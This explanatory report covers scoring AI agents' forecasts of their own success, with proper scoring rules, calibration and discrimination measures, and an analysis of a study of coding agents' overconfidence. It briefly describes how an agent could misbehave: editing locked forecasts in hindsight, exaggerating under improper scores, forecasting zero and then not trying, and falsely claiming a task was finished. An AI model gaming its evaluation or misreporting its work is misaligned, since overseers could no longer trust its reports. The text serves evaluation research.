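# Testing the calibration of AI agents with forecasts made before and after they act

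## How a forecast-then-act test works and how forecasts are scored

A forecast-then-act test measures how well an AI agent can predict the results of its actions. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as reading files and running commands, and uses the result of each step to choose the next. The experimenter asks the agent for a probability ("how likely is it that this repair will work?") or a range of values, stores the answer, lets the agent act, and then compares the answer with what happened. A run is one attempt at one task, from the first observation to the end. Over many runs, the experimenter can check whether outcomes the agent gave an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

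Anyone running an agent on a live system has to decide when to let it proceed and when to call a person. The agent's own estimate of its chance of success could guide that decision with little extra work, if it were roughly right. Weather forecasters faced the problem of checking such estimates much earlier, and most of the scoring methods come from them. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for the US Weather Bureau's rain forecasts. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), such scores grew into a general theory during the 1970s, with uses in meteorology, economics and psychology. Unlike a meteorologist, an agent can affect the outcome it forecasts.

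### The sequence of a test

Take an invented case. A web service has started returning errors, and an agent has to repair it.

1. The experimenter defines the event. The repair counts as a success if, 30 minutes after the start, the service answers 100 test requests in a row without an error. Anything else, including a crashed run, counts as a failure.
2. The agent reads the logs, changes nothing yet, and gives a probability of success: 0.8. This is the pre-action forecast.
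3. The experimenter locks the forecast, which means storing it with a time stamp where the agent cannot write.
4. The agent starts on the repair. Partway through, the experimenter changes the password of the database behind the service and does not tell the agent. A hidden change of this kind is a perturbation.
5. The agent, which has meanwhile run into some new error messages, gives a second probability for the same event: 0.5. This is a post-perturbation forecast, and the experimenter locks it too. (In an undisturbed run, a forecast that comes after the action but before the result is a post-action forecast.)
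6. The experimenter sends the 100 requests. The service fails, and only now does anyone learn the outcome.
7. The experimenter scores both forecasts with a rule fixed before the run.

A test that leaves out a step usually still produces a number, but the number can be misleading. If nobody defined the event beforehand and the service comes back but drops one request in fifty, someone has to decide afterwards whether that was a success. The same forecast of 0.8 gets a very good score if it was and a bad one if it wasn't. Similarly, if the experimenter throws out crashed runs after seeing them, the success rate goes up and an overconfident agent starts to look well calibrated.

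If the agent can still edit its forecast after it acts, the score may measure hindsight. With write access to the file, the agent could run the tests, see them fail and change 0.8 to 0.05. It might do this routinely, with no intent to deceive, if its instructions are to keep its notes up to date. In a milder version of this problem, the time stamp is correct but the agent had already run the final check on its own before it made the forecast. It is then a valid post-action forecast, but it doesn't measure what the agent could foresee before it acted.

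The second forecast is meant to show whether the agent takes in new evidence, but a single run can't establish this. The agent might have dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 in response to the changed password, or it might become less sure during any long run. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs comparison runs with no hidden change. The experimenter also needs them to judge the first forecast fairly, because the agent gave its 0.8 before the environment was altered. Perhaps eight in ten such repairs would have worked without the change, but the altered run can't show this.

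### What the forecast is about

"Will the repair work?" is a question about the agent's own success, and it is easy to confuse with two other questions an experimenter might ask the same agent about the same web service.

One kind of forecast is about the effect of an intervention, meaning a deliberate action such as doubling the number of database connections. For example, an agent might forecast how far this will reduce the error rate compared with leaving the service alone. Because the answer is a difference between two situations, the ground truth has to include an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention. The forecast will often be a range, such as "2 to 6 percentage points", which can be graded with interval scores that penalize both width and misses.

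The other is about the cause of the failure. The agent gives a diagnosis ("an expired certificate, 70%"), possibly with probabilities spread over several causes. The experimenter can check the diagnosis only if they know the true cause, for instance because they planted the fault.

An agent can be good at fixing a fault, diagnosing it or forecasting success without being good at the other two. It can fix a service by restarting the machine without knowing what was wrong. It can correctly identify an expired certificate as the cause but lack permission to replace it. It can also give success a probability of 0.95 and be right, yet have contributed nothing because the service was about to recover anyway. Good forecasts of success therefore do not, by themselves, show that an agent understands what its actions do.

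### The Brier score and the log score

Let $p$ be the stated probability of an event, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference, $(p-y)^2$. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

In the web-service case the repair failed, so $y=0$. The first forecast has a Brier score of $0.8^2 = 0.64$ and the second $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The failure had a probability of 0.2 under the first forecast and 0.5 under the second, so the log scores are $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ and $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$. If the repair had worked, the first forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22, while the second forecast's scores would still have been 0.25 and 0.69. A forecast of 0.5 gets the same scores whether the repair works or fails, which is another reason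 not to read much into a single run.

(One trap for anyone comparing numbers between papers: Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so his original score runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the form above.)

His reason for proposing the score was that forecasters had learned to game the older ones. He described them as "playing the system": working out which forecast would do best under the verification scheme and writing that down in place of what they expected. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the technical report behind their much-used journal article of 2007, give the general definition. They treat scores as rewards, so the version here has the sign turned round. Let $q$ be the true probability of the event and let $S(p;q)$ be the expected score of a forecaster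 who reports $p$. The rule is proper if

$$S(q;q) \le S(p;q) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q,$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p=q$. Under a proper rule honesty is never worse than the alternatives. Under a strictly proper rule every other report is worse.

The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. With probability $q$ the event happens and the score is $(1-p)^2$; with probability $1-q$ it does not and the score is $p^2$. So

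$$S(p;q) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= p^2 - 2pq + q$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when $p=q$ and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If the true chance of a successful repair is 0.8, a report of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a report of 1 and 0.25 for a report of 0.5.

A sensible-looking score can easily fail this test. Take the plain distance $|p-y|$, where lower is better. With a true chance of 0.8, the honest report has an expected score of 0.32 and a report of 1 has 0.20, so an agent that learned from this score would learn to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery show the same defect in a similar linear score for continuous quantities. Their example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper is the zero-one score, which depends only on whether the outcome forecast as likelier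 happened. An agent with a true chance of 0.8 gets the same score whether it reports 0.51, 0.8 or 0.99, so the score doesn't show whether the reported probability was accurate.

The proof holds $q$ fixed while $p$ varies. This is safe for rain, because the forecast doesn't affect the weather. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) explicitly makes the corresponding assumption that the agent cannot modify its environment. But an agent that forecasts its own repair can change $q$, most simply by forecasting 0 and then not trying.

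The log score is strictly proper too, so the choice between them has to rest on something else. The main difference is how they handle confident errors. These are the scores when the repair fails:

| Stated probability of success | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 6.91 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

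The Brier score penalizes a failure almost equally whether the forecast was 0.99 or 0.999. Under the log score, each extra nine adds 2.3 to the penalty, and a single failure after a forecast of exactly 1 makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts were. Researchers who use the log score on agents that may answer "100%" therefore have to cap the probabilities, and their choice of cap (0.99 or 0.999, say) determines how much the worst errors count.

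Gneiting and Raftery discuss a result by the statistician Mark Schervish that helps in choosing between the Brier and log scores. Users might let the agent proceed only if its stated probability is above some threshold $c$. Under mild conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted total, over all thresholds, of the losses these users suffer from bad forecasts. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score's weights are proportional to $1/(c(1-c))$, which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. If the agent can delete a production database, the relevant users have very high thresholds, so the log score is probably the better fit, even though it can be infinite. For ordinary repairs, where a failed attempt wastes some time, the Brier score seems fine.

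### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When forecasts are well calibrated, about 70% of the runs given a 70% chance of success do succeed. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the runs that succeed from those that fail, even if the probabilities don't match the observed frequencies.

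Suppose three agents each attempt the same 100 repairs and get the same results. Each agent fixes 45 of the 50 easy faults and 15 of the 50 hard ones, for 60 successes in all. The constant agent forecasts a 0.6 probability of success for every repair. The informed agent gives 0.9 for the easy faults and 0.3 for the hard ones. The overconfident agent also gives 0.9 for the easy faults, but 0.7 for the hard ones.

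The usual number for calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used it as their main measure when they found that the image classifiers of the time were more confident than their accuracy justified, and they credit it to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. The analyst sorts the $n$ forecasts into $M$ bins of equal width, $B_1$ to $B_M$, takes the gap between the average stated probability and the observed success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

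$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{average forecast}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For a classifier, the success rate is the share of correct labels. The overconfident agent's forecasts match its success rate on the easy half and are 0.4 too high on the hard half, so its ECE is 0.20. The other two agents have an ECE of 0.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Here there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a success and a failure. For the informed agent, the success has the higher forecast in 1,575 pairs and 750 are ties, which gives 0.81. The overconfident agent also gets 0.81, even though its hard-half forecasts are far off, because it ranks the runs in the same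 order and the AUROC depends only on that order. The constant agent ties on every pair and gets 0.5, the value for guessing.

The constant agent is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide which repairs to supervise. Simeone makes the point more generally, noting that a forecaster who makes full use of the evidence and one who ignores it and repeats the base rate are both calibrated. In Brier's table of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.21 in the modern form of his score, while the actual forecasts did better, at about 0.10.

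### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can be taken apart so that the two abilities show up separately. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, credits the split to a 1973 paper by Murphy. Suppose the agent uses only $K$ distinct probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and states $p_k$ in $n_k$ of its $N$ runs. Let $o_k$ be the success rate in those runs and $\bar{o}$ the success rate overall. Then the average Brier score is

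$$\underbrace{\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - \bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability, the calibration part, is similar to ECE but squares the gaps. Despite the name, smaller is better. Resolution, the discrimination part, is large when different forecasts go with different success rates, and larger is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. For the 100 repairs it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

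| Agent | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.6) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Informed (0.9 / 0.3) | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident (0.9 / 0.7) | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The constant and the overconfident agent have nearly the same Brier score for different reasons. Siegert derives reliability and resolution by replacing each stated probability with the success rate observed when the agent stated it, which gives a recalibrated forecast. Reliability is the resulting drop in Brier score, which is 0.23 − 0.15 = 0.08 for the overconfident agent. Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecast scores than a constant one, here 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09. A table that turns the overconfident agent's "0.7" into "0.3" therefore makes it as good as the informed agent, but no such table helps the constant agent. Zhu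 and Ebert, two weather-service researchers, state the general rule that statistical correction can repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. For agents, the repair depends on future runs resembling past ones, and a perturbation can break that resemblance.

If an agent states a different probability in every run (0.71, 0.72, 0.735), each $o_k$ is 0 or 1, resolution is at its maximum, and the formula's split into three terms is meaningless. Grouping the forecasts into bins avoids this, but then the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, show that two more terms are needed, one for how much the forecasts vary inside each bin and one for how far that variation follows the outcomes. In their example of 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature, the three-term sum exceeded the true Brier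 score by up to 25% when there were few bins. An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by having the agent answer in steps of ten percentage points.

### Why ECE needs a companion

ECE is the most popular of these measures and the weakest when read alone. It is not a proper score, as the constant agent's ECE of 0 suggests. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work by Haghtalab and colleagues, in which a forecaster who knows the true probabilities does better by misreporting them. To illustrate with numbers, suppose there are 300 events: 100 fair coin flips, then 100 events that certainly do not happen, then 100 that certainly do. The honest forecaster says 0.5, then 0, then 1. If 56 of the flips come up heads, the forecasts of 0.5 are off by 0.06 on a third of the events, so the ECE is 0.02. A strategic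 forecaster sees the surplus of heads and also says 0.5 for the first 12 of the certain non-events. Now exactly 56 of its 112 forecasts of 0.5 come true, and its ECE is 0. But its average Brier score is worse, at 0.093 instead of 0.083, because it gave a probability of 0.5 to 12 events it knew would not happen.

The trick works only for a forecaster that learns the outcomes as it goes along, so it matters mainly when an agent sees the results of its earlier runs. Gokul and colleagues prove that, in that setting, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated records can make honest forecasting the best strategy in every case. They come extremely close, in part by adding a small amount of the Brier score, which measures squared error.

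ECE can also change sharply when the forecasts barely change. If every forecast is 0.5 and half the runs succeed, ECE is 0. If the forecasts are instead 0.501 for the runs that succeed and 0.499 for the runs that fail, and there is a bin edge at 0.5, ECE is 0.499.

Sample size is the problem most likely to matter in practice, because agent runs are expensive and many tests have few of them. Suppose a perfectly calibrated agent has 50 runs, ten each at true chances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Its ECE will average about 0.10 from chance alone. An agent that forecasts 0.6 in all 50 runs, when 0.6 is the true overall rate, will average about 0.055, because all its runs fall in one bin and more of the noise averages out. It therefore looks better calibrated, even though its forecasts are less informative. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) describes this bias towards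 coarse forecasts as a general fault of calibration measures that do not make honest forecasting the best strategy. An ECE of 0.08 from a few dozen runs is very weak evidence about calibration unless it is reported with the ECE a calibrated agent would average on the same number of runs.

### Comparing one agent with another

Brier scores are harder to compare between agents than between weather forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only over the same set of situations, because some events are easier to predict than others. Two meteorologists in one city forecast the same rain, but two agents that forecast their own success on the same tasks are forecasting different events, since one may solve 95% of the tasks and the other half. The stronger agent can forecast 0.95 every time and get a Brier score of 0.0475 without telling its successes from its failures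 at all. The weaker agent gets 0.25 if it forecasts 0.5 every time, and it has to be very good at telling its successes from its failures to get close to 0.0475.

A common correction is the skill score, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's score to that of a reference forecast. If the reference is a constant forecast of the agent's own success rate, the informed agent above has a skill score of 0.375 and the overconfident agent 0.04. Skill scores are technically not proper, even when they are built from a proper score, but Gneiting and Raftery cite Murphy's result that for the Brier score the gain from misreporting probabilities shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

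The reference forecast also has to be a plausible alternative to the forecast being scored. Siegert calls the constant base rate "often a poor choice" and recommends using whatever forecast one would fall back on if the real one were missing. For the 100 repairs, that might be a table of past success rates for easy and hard faults. Such a table would score 0.15, the same as the informed agent, without anyone examining the individual repair.

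## Coding agents asked for their chance of success before, during and after a repair

A programmer who gives a bug to an AI agent could ask for its chance of success before it starts, while it works, or after it has written its patch (the proposed change to the code). Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested estimates from all three stages on 100 tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). Nearly all the average estimates were far too high. Models that saw the finished patch had more evidence to go on, but they were barely better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones.

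The tasks are a random sample from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent gets a description of a problem in a real software project and has to change the code so that a set of tests passes. The test results are the ground truth for the agents' forecasts. The repairs are fairly large, averaging 107 changed lines across about four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

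### What each estimator could see

For each estimate, Kaddour and colleagues started a separate agent, the estimator, instead of asking the agent that did the repair. The estimator runs on the same underlying model but has no memory of the work and can't influence the outcome it forecasts. Its estimate is therefore a model's forecast of what another copy of itself will do, which isn't quite the same as an agent's view of its own work.

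| Time of the estimate | What the estimator sees | What the prompt asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Task description, original code | Explore the code, then estimate the chance of success |
| At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | The same, plus the steps taken so far | Judge whether the approach is sound, whether the agent has found the root cause and whether it seems confused |
| After the repair | Task description, patch, code with the patch applied | Review the patch and estimate the chance that it is correct |
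| After the repair, bug-finding prompt | The same as in an ordinary review | Actively look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps, then estimate |

All estimators could open files, search the code and look at the version history, but they couldn't edit anything or run any code. This stopped them from half-solving the task before the repair and judging their own attempt, and from looking at test results after it. They made the estimates after the repair by reading the patch. A coding agent would normally run some tests before calling a repair finished, and the experiment doesn't show how good its estimate would be then.

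The checkpoints during the run are set at fractions of its total number of steps, which is unknown until the run ends, so someone supervising a live agent couldn't ask for an estimate at exactly the halfway point.

### How far off the estimates were

After the repair, the average estimate was 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. The estimates before the repair were no better on the whole, and Gemini's averaged 99%.

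| Model (success rate) | Estimate | Average | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (35%) | Before | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After, bug-finding | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini (22%) | Before | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After, bug-finding | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude (27%) | Before | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
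| | After | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After, bug-finding | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

These Brier scores are bad even compared with those of constant forecasts. With a success rate of 35%, always saying 0.35 would score 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Always saying 0.73 would add the squared difference between 0.73 and 0.35, which is 0.38² = 0.1444, for a total of about 0.372. GPT's estimates after the repair scored 0.40, so it would have done slightly better by saying 73% every time. Always saying 0.5 would have scored 0.25, and none of the nine sets of estimates in the table beats that.

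After the repair, Gemini's estimates averaged 77% and scored 0.65, much worse than the score of about 0.47 that a constant estimate of 77% would have earned. Assigning 100% to a random 77% of the patches and 0% to the rest would also score 0.65. This fits the observation by Kaddour and colleagues that Gemini's estimates bunch near 100% whatever the outcome.

The estimators may be overconfident partly because they don't know how hard the benchmark is. The prompt excerpts in the paper don't include the solver's past success rate, and anyone who had seen twenty earlier runs would have given much lower estimates. This would explain the high average, but not why GPT gave its successful patches almost the same estimates as its failed ones.

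Models might also be overconfident because they favour their own work. In a small side experiment with 25 patches per condition, GPT seemed to do this, giving its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini, however, gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. Forecasts were too high in every combination, so self-preference can't be the main cause. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same gap between confidence and success for three other ways of asking, and suggests that an agent which has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. That can't fully explain the overconfidence either, because the estimators in the SWE-bench Pro experiment had not committed to any action.

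### Confidence during the run

| Model | Average estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.67, 0.63, 0.47 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini | 0.87, 0.80, 0.67 | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude | 0.58, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. The average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout, so a supervisor could not have relied on the drop to decide which runs to stop early.

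GPT's ECE nevertheless improved from 0.32 to 0.19, because its average estimate fell towards its success rate of 35%. Its AUROC was 0.53 at both the start and the end. Claude's average estimate fell past its success rate and ended 10 percentage points below it. Only Gemini's AUROC rose, but Gemini had just 22 successes, and Kaddour and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these figures.

They describe Claude as a partial exception because the size of its fall in confidence was weakly correlated with the outcome (r = −0.20, p = 0.04). But the correlation has the wrong sign for a warning signal, since Claude's estimates fell by an average of 0.46 in runs that succeeded and 0.38 in runs that failed. A rule that stopped runs after a sharp fall in confidence would have stopped slightly more of the successful runs than of the failed ones.

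It is also strange that Claude's average forecast was 17% three-quarters of the way through a repair but 61% for the finished patch. One estimator read the record of an unfinished repair, and the other read the finished patch without the record. Perhaps the model lowers its forecast just because a run is unfinished, in which case falling confidence is weak evidence that the repair is in trouble. Kaddour's team scored each checkpoint separately, although there are also scores for a whole sequence of forecasts. They note that *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) also found systematic overconfidence. That study includes forecasts made after each tool call on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of repairs.

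### Whether the bug-finding prompt adds information

Telling the estimator to look for bugs improved its calibration in all three models. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one of the published examples, an ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a small patch that ended up failing. The patch added a missing field to a search request, but the bug-hunting reviewer found that another function would drop the field before it reached the user, and put the chance at 25%.

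The prompt may help the model find real faults, as that example suggests, or it may just lower the model's estimates overall. When most patches fail, lowering every estimate by the same amount improves calibration even if the model has found nothing new.

To separate the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues subtracted each patch's bug-finding estimate from its ordinary estimate, then averaged the differences separately for patches that passed and patches that failed. If the prompt only makes the model more pessimistic, the two averages should be about equal. If it helps the model find faults, the estimates should fall further for the patches that failed.

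| Model | Average fall, patches that passed | Average fall, patches that failed | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the fall was nearly the same on successes and failures. For Gemini and Claude, it was larger on failures, and their AUROCs rose (from 0.51 to 0.57 and from 0.55 to 0.64, respectively). Kaddour and colleagues conclude that the prompt gives these two models a better signal, but they acknowledge that neither difference is significant, so the conclusion is rather stronger than the evidence supports.

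The Brier scores suggest that any added information was small. A Brier score is an average squared error, which equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. Shifting every estimate by the same amount changes only the first term. That term fell by about 0.08 for GPT, 0.14 for Gemini and 0.08 for Claude, out of total improvements of 0.09, 0.14 and 0.10. So subtracting a constant from every ordinary estimate would have achieved most of the gain for Claude and practically all of it for the other two.

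Even if the gain in information is real, it might come from longer review rather than the wording of the prompt. The bug-finding estimators took 23.4 steps on average and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for ordinary review. The experiment didn't test whether reviewers told to spend twice as long, with no mention of bugs, would have improved as much.

The bug-finding prompt also made the models agree less often. Before the repair, the three models' estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those agreements were correct. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. The authors see this as productive disagreement. They may be right, but most of these patches failed, so pushing more estimates below 50% would by itself tend to produce more correct agreements.

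### What rescaling achieved for GPT

If all the prompt does for GPT is lower the estimates, a formula can do it more cheaply. Platt scaling is a common one. It replaces each stated probability $p$ with

$$p' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bp)}},$$

where the analyst chooses $a$ and $b$ to fit a set of runs whose outcomes are already known. A positive $b$ leaves the AUROC unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues report that Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews brought the ECE down to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt.

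The paper gives this figure in one sentence and doesn't describe a separate test set or any cross-validation (fitting on some of the runs and testing on the others, in rotation). It matters a great deal whether the rescaled forecasts were tested on the same runs used for fitting, because on those runs the standard method makes the average rescaled forecast equal the success rate. GPT's ordinary estimates were also only 0.01 higher on average for successes than for failures, so the fitted curve was probably almost flat and nearly every patch got a new estimate of around 0.35. The rescaled estimates would then resemble those of the constant agent in the 100 invented repairs, with an ECE close to 0.

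The result would probably have been worse on new runs. If the analyst split the 100 runs at random, fitting on 50 and testing on the other 50, a completely flat curve would have an average ECE of about 0.08, because the success rates of two random halves usually differ by about that much. An ECE of 0.01 therefore suggests that the curve was tested on the same runs used to fit it, although cross-validation with pooled results can also give a very low ECE when the forecasts are nearly constant.

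For comparison, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) evaluated calibrators on test sets and found that the best ECE from ordinary Platt scaling was below 0.08 on two kinds of code revision, but that ECE generally stayed above 0.14 on a third. A low ECE can be misleading, however. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) tested a method that used a substitute model's token probabilities for the agent's last action. It looked well calibrated, but its ability to separate successes from failures was near chance.

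The argument that the bug-finding prompt adds no new information about GPT's patches still holds, because it rests on the uniform fall and the slight drop in AUROC. The prompt does have a practical advantage over rescaling, which requires runs with known outcomes. Someone using a newly released model on their own code may not have any.

### Whether less information gives better discrimination

Surprisingly, the study reports that estimators separated successes from failures better before the repair than after it, when they could also see the patch. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case, the estimator initially gave a 45% chance of success because the repair required the exact name of a Chromium browser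 setting, which it couldn't look up. After seeing a sensible-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

The 95% confidence intervals are very wide:

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) |
| Claude | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |

The authors acknowledge that no single difference is significant, and they base their claim on the pattern holding in all three models. This is weak support, because three independent comparisons would all point the same way a quarter of the time even if the patch made no difference. The comparisons also aren't fully independent, since the models worked on the same 100 tasks. Gemini's result adds little, because its estimates before the repair averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

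In the abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Kaddour and colleagues state without qualification that less information achieves better discrimination. In the preprint's abstract, they write that it "tends to" do so and that the differences are "not always significant". None of the differences is significant, so even this wording overstates the result.

Two results also count against blaming the extra information. When Claude saw the same patches with the bug-finding prompt, its AUROC returned to 0.64. For GPT, taking the higher of its before and after estimates for each task gave an AUROC of 0.68, better than either alone, which would be odd if the patch only misled it. With 100 tasks, this could easily be noise too. The safest reading is that seeing the patch didn't help much, and that the study doesn't establish whether it did harm.

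Results from another kind of task match the coding study's halfway through but clearly differ at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. The agents often switched lines of search, so their early estimates were frequently about a line they later dropped.

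The type of task may explain this. An agent that has found a candidate answer can check it against each clue in the question, whereas an estimator that reads a patch without running it has to guess whether it will pass hidden tests. The agents in the search experiment were also rating their own work and could see the whole run.

Models sometimes fail to use evidence that is in the record. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that claimed to have finished a task when they hadn't. On the customer-service benchmark tau2-bench, no combination of five judge models and five prompting strategies got above an AUROC of 0.65 at spotting these false claims, while a classifier based on weighted word counts reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. The judges relied heavily on confident closing language.

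### Newer models

The three models in the SWE-bench Pro experiment are now several releases old. Later studies test parts of the result on newer models, but none of the studies in this report repeats the comparison of estimates made before and after a repair.

The closest study is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), which had models including GPT-6 Astra review finished code without knowing who wrote it. The models correctly judged whether the code was correct 53% of the time. That fits with the AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary review, and it suggests that better coding ability hasn't brought much better reviewing. But the reviewers answered yes or no, so the result can't show whether newer models state sensible probabilities. An outside check helped more. Telling an agent each time a request failed verification, and allowing one repair, raised the share of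 20-request projects completed from 51% to 59%.

*AgentTime* (2026) reports a related result about running time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 forecast how long programming tasks would take them, and giving them more information beforehand didn't consistently reduce the error. Sol already tended to overestimate, and its forecasts became longer with more information.

Findings of overconfidence are hard to carry over from one generation of models to the next, because overconfidence depends on the success rate. King and colleagues collected runs on the harder part of SWE-bench Verified in which GPT-5.5 succeeded 73.9% of the time. An estimator that always gave 73%, GPT-5.2-Codex's average on SWE-bench Pro, would be almost perfectly calibrated on those runs even if it had no information about its own limits.

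Their own method has a model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, read the record of a run and split "the agent succeeded" into smaller claims. The model estimates the probability of each claim separately, and the method multiplies these estimates. It had the lowest ECE and Brier score on all three of their benchmarks. Multiplying also lowers the final estimate: five claims at 0.93 each give 0.70. The test that Kaddour and colleagues applied to the bug-finding prompt would therefore be worth running here too.

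## Whether agents act on their forecasts when failure is costly

The estimates that models gave on SWE-bench Pro had no consequences. When an agent can decline a task and a failed attempt costs money, it has to decide whether its estimate justifies an attempt. It can lose money because the estimate is too high or because it ignores a reasonable one. Studies so far disagree about which is the bigger problem.

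### When an attempt is worth making

Let $p$ be the chance of success, $G$ the gain from a success and $L$ the loss from a failure, and suppose that declining gains and loses nothing. On average, an attempt pays if

$$pG > (1-p)L, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}.$$

With equal stakes the threshold is 0.5. If a failure costs nine times what a success earns, it is 0.9.

Suppose someone pays GPT-5.2-Codex $1 for every SWE-bench Pro task it solves and charges it $1 for every failure. Its estimates before the repair averaged 70%, but it solved only 35% of the tasks. If it uses the 70% average as its estimate for every task, it expects to make 0.70 − 0.30 = $0.40 per attempt, so it accepts them all. It actually loses 0.65 − 0.35 = $0.30 per attempt. With an accurate estimate of 35%, it would have expected that loss and declined.

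The same overconfidence does no harm at other stakes. If a failure costs $3, the threshold is 0.75, and the agent declines whether it estimates its chance of success at 0.35 or 0.70. If a failure costs 25 cents, it should accept either way. The error changes the decision only when the threshold lies between the true and the stated probability, here when a failure costs between about $0.54 and $2.33.

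### Forecasts on short and long coding tasks

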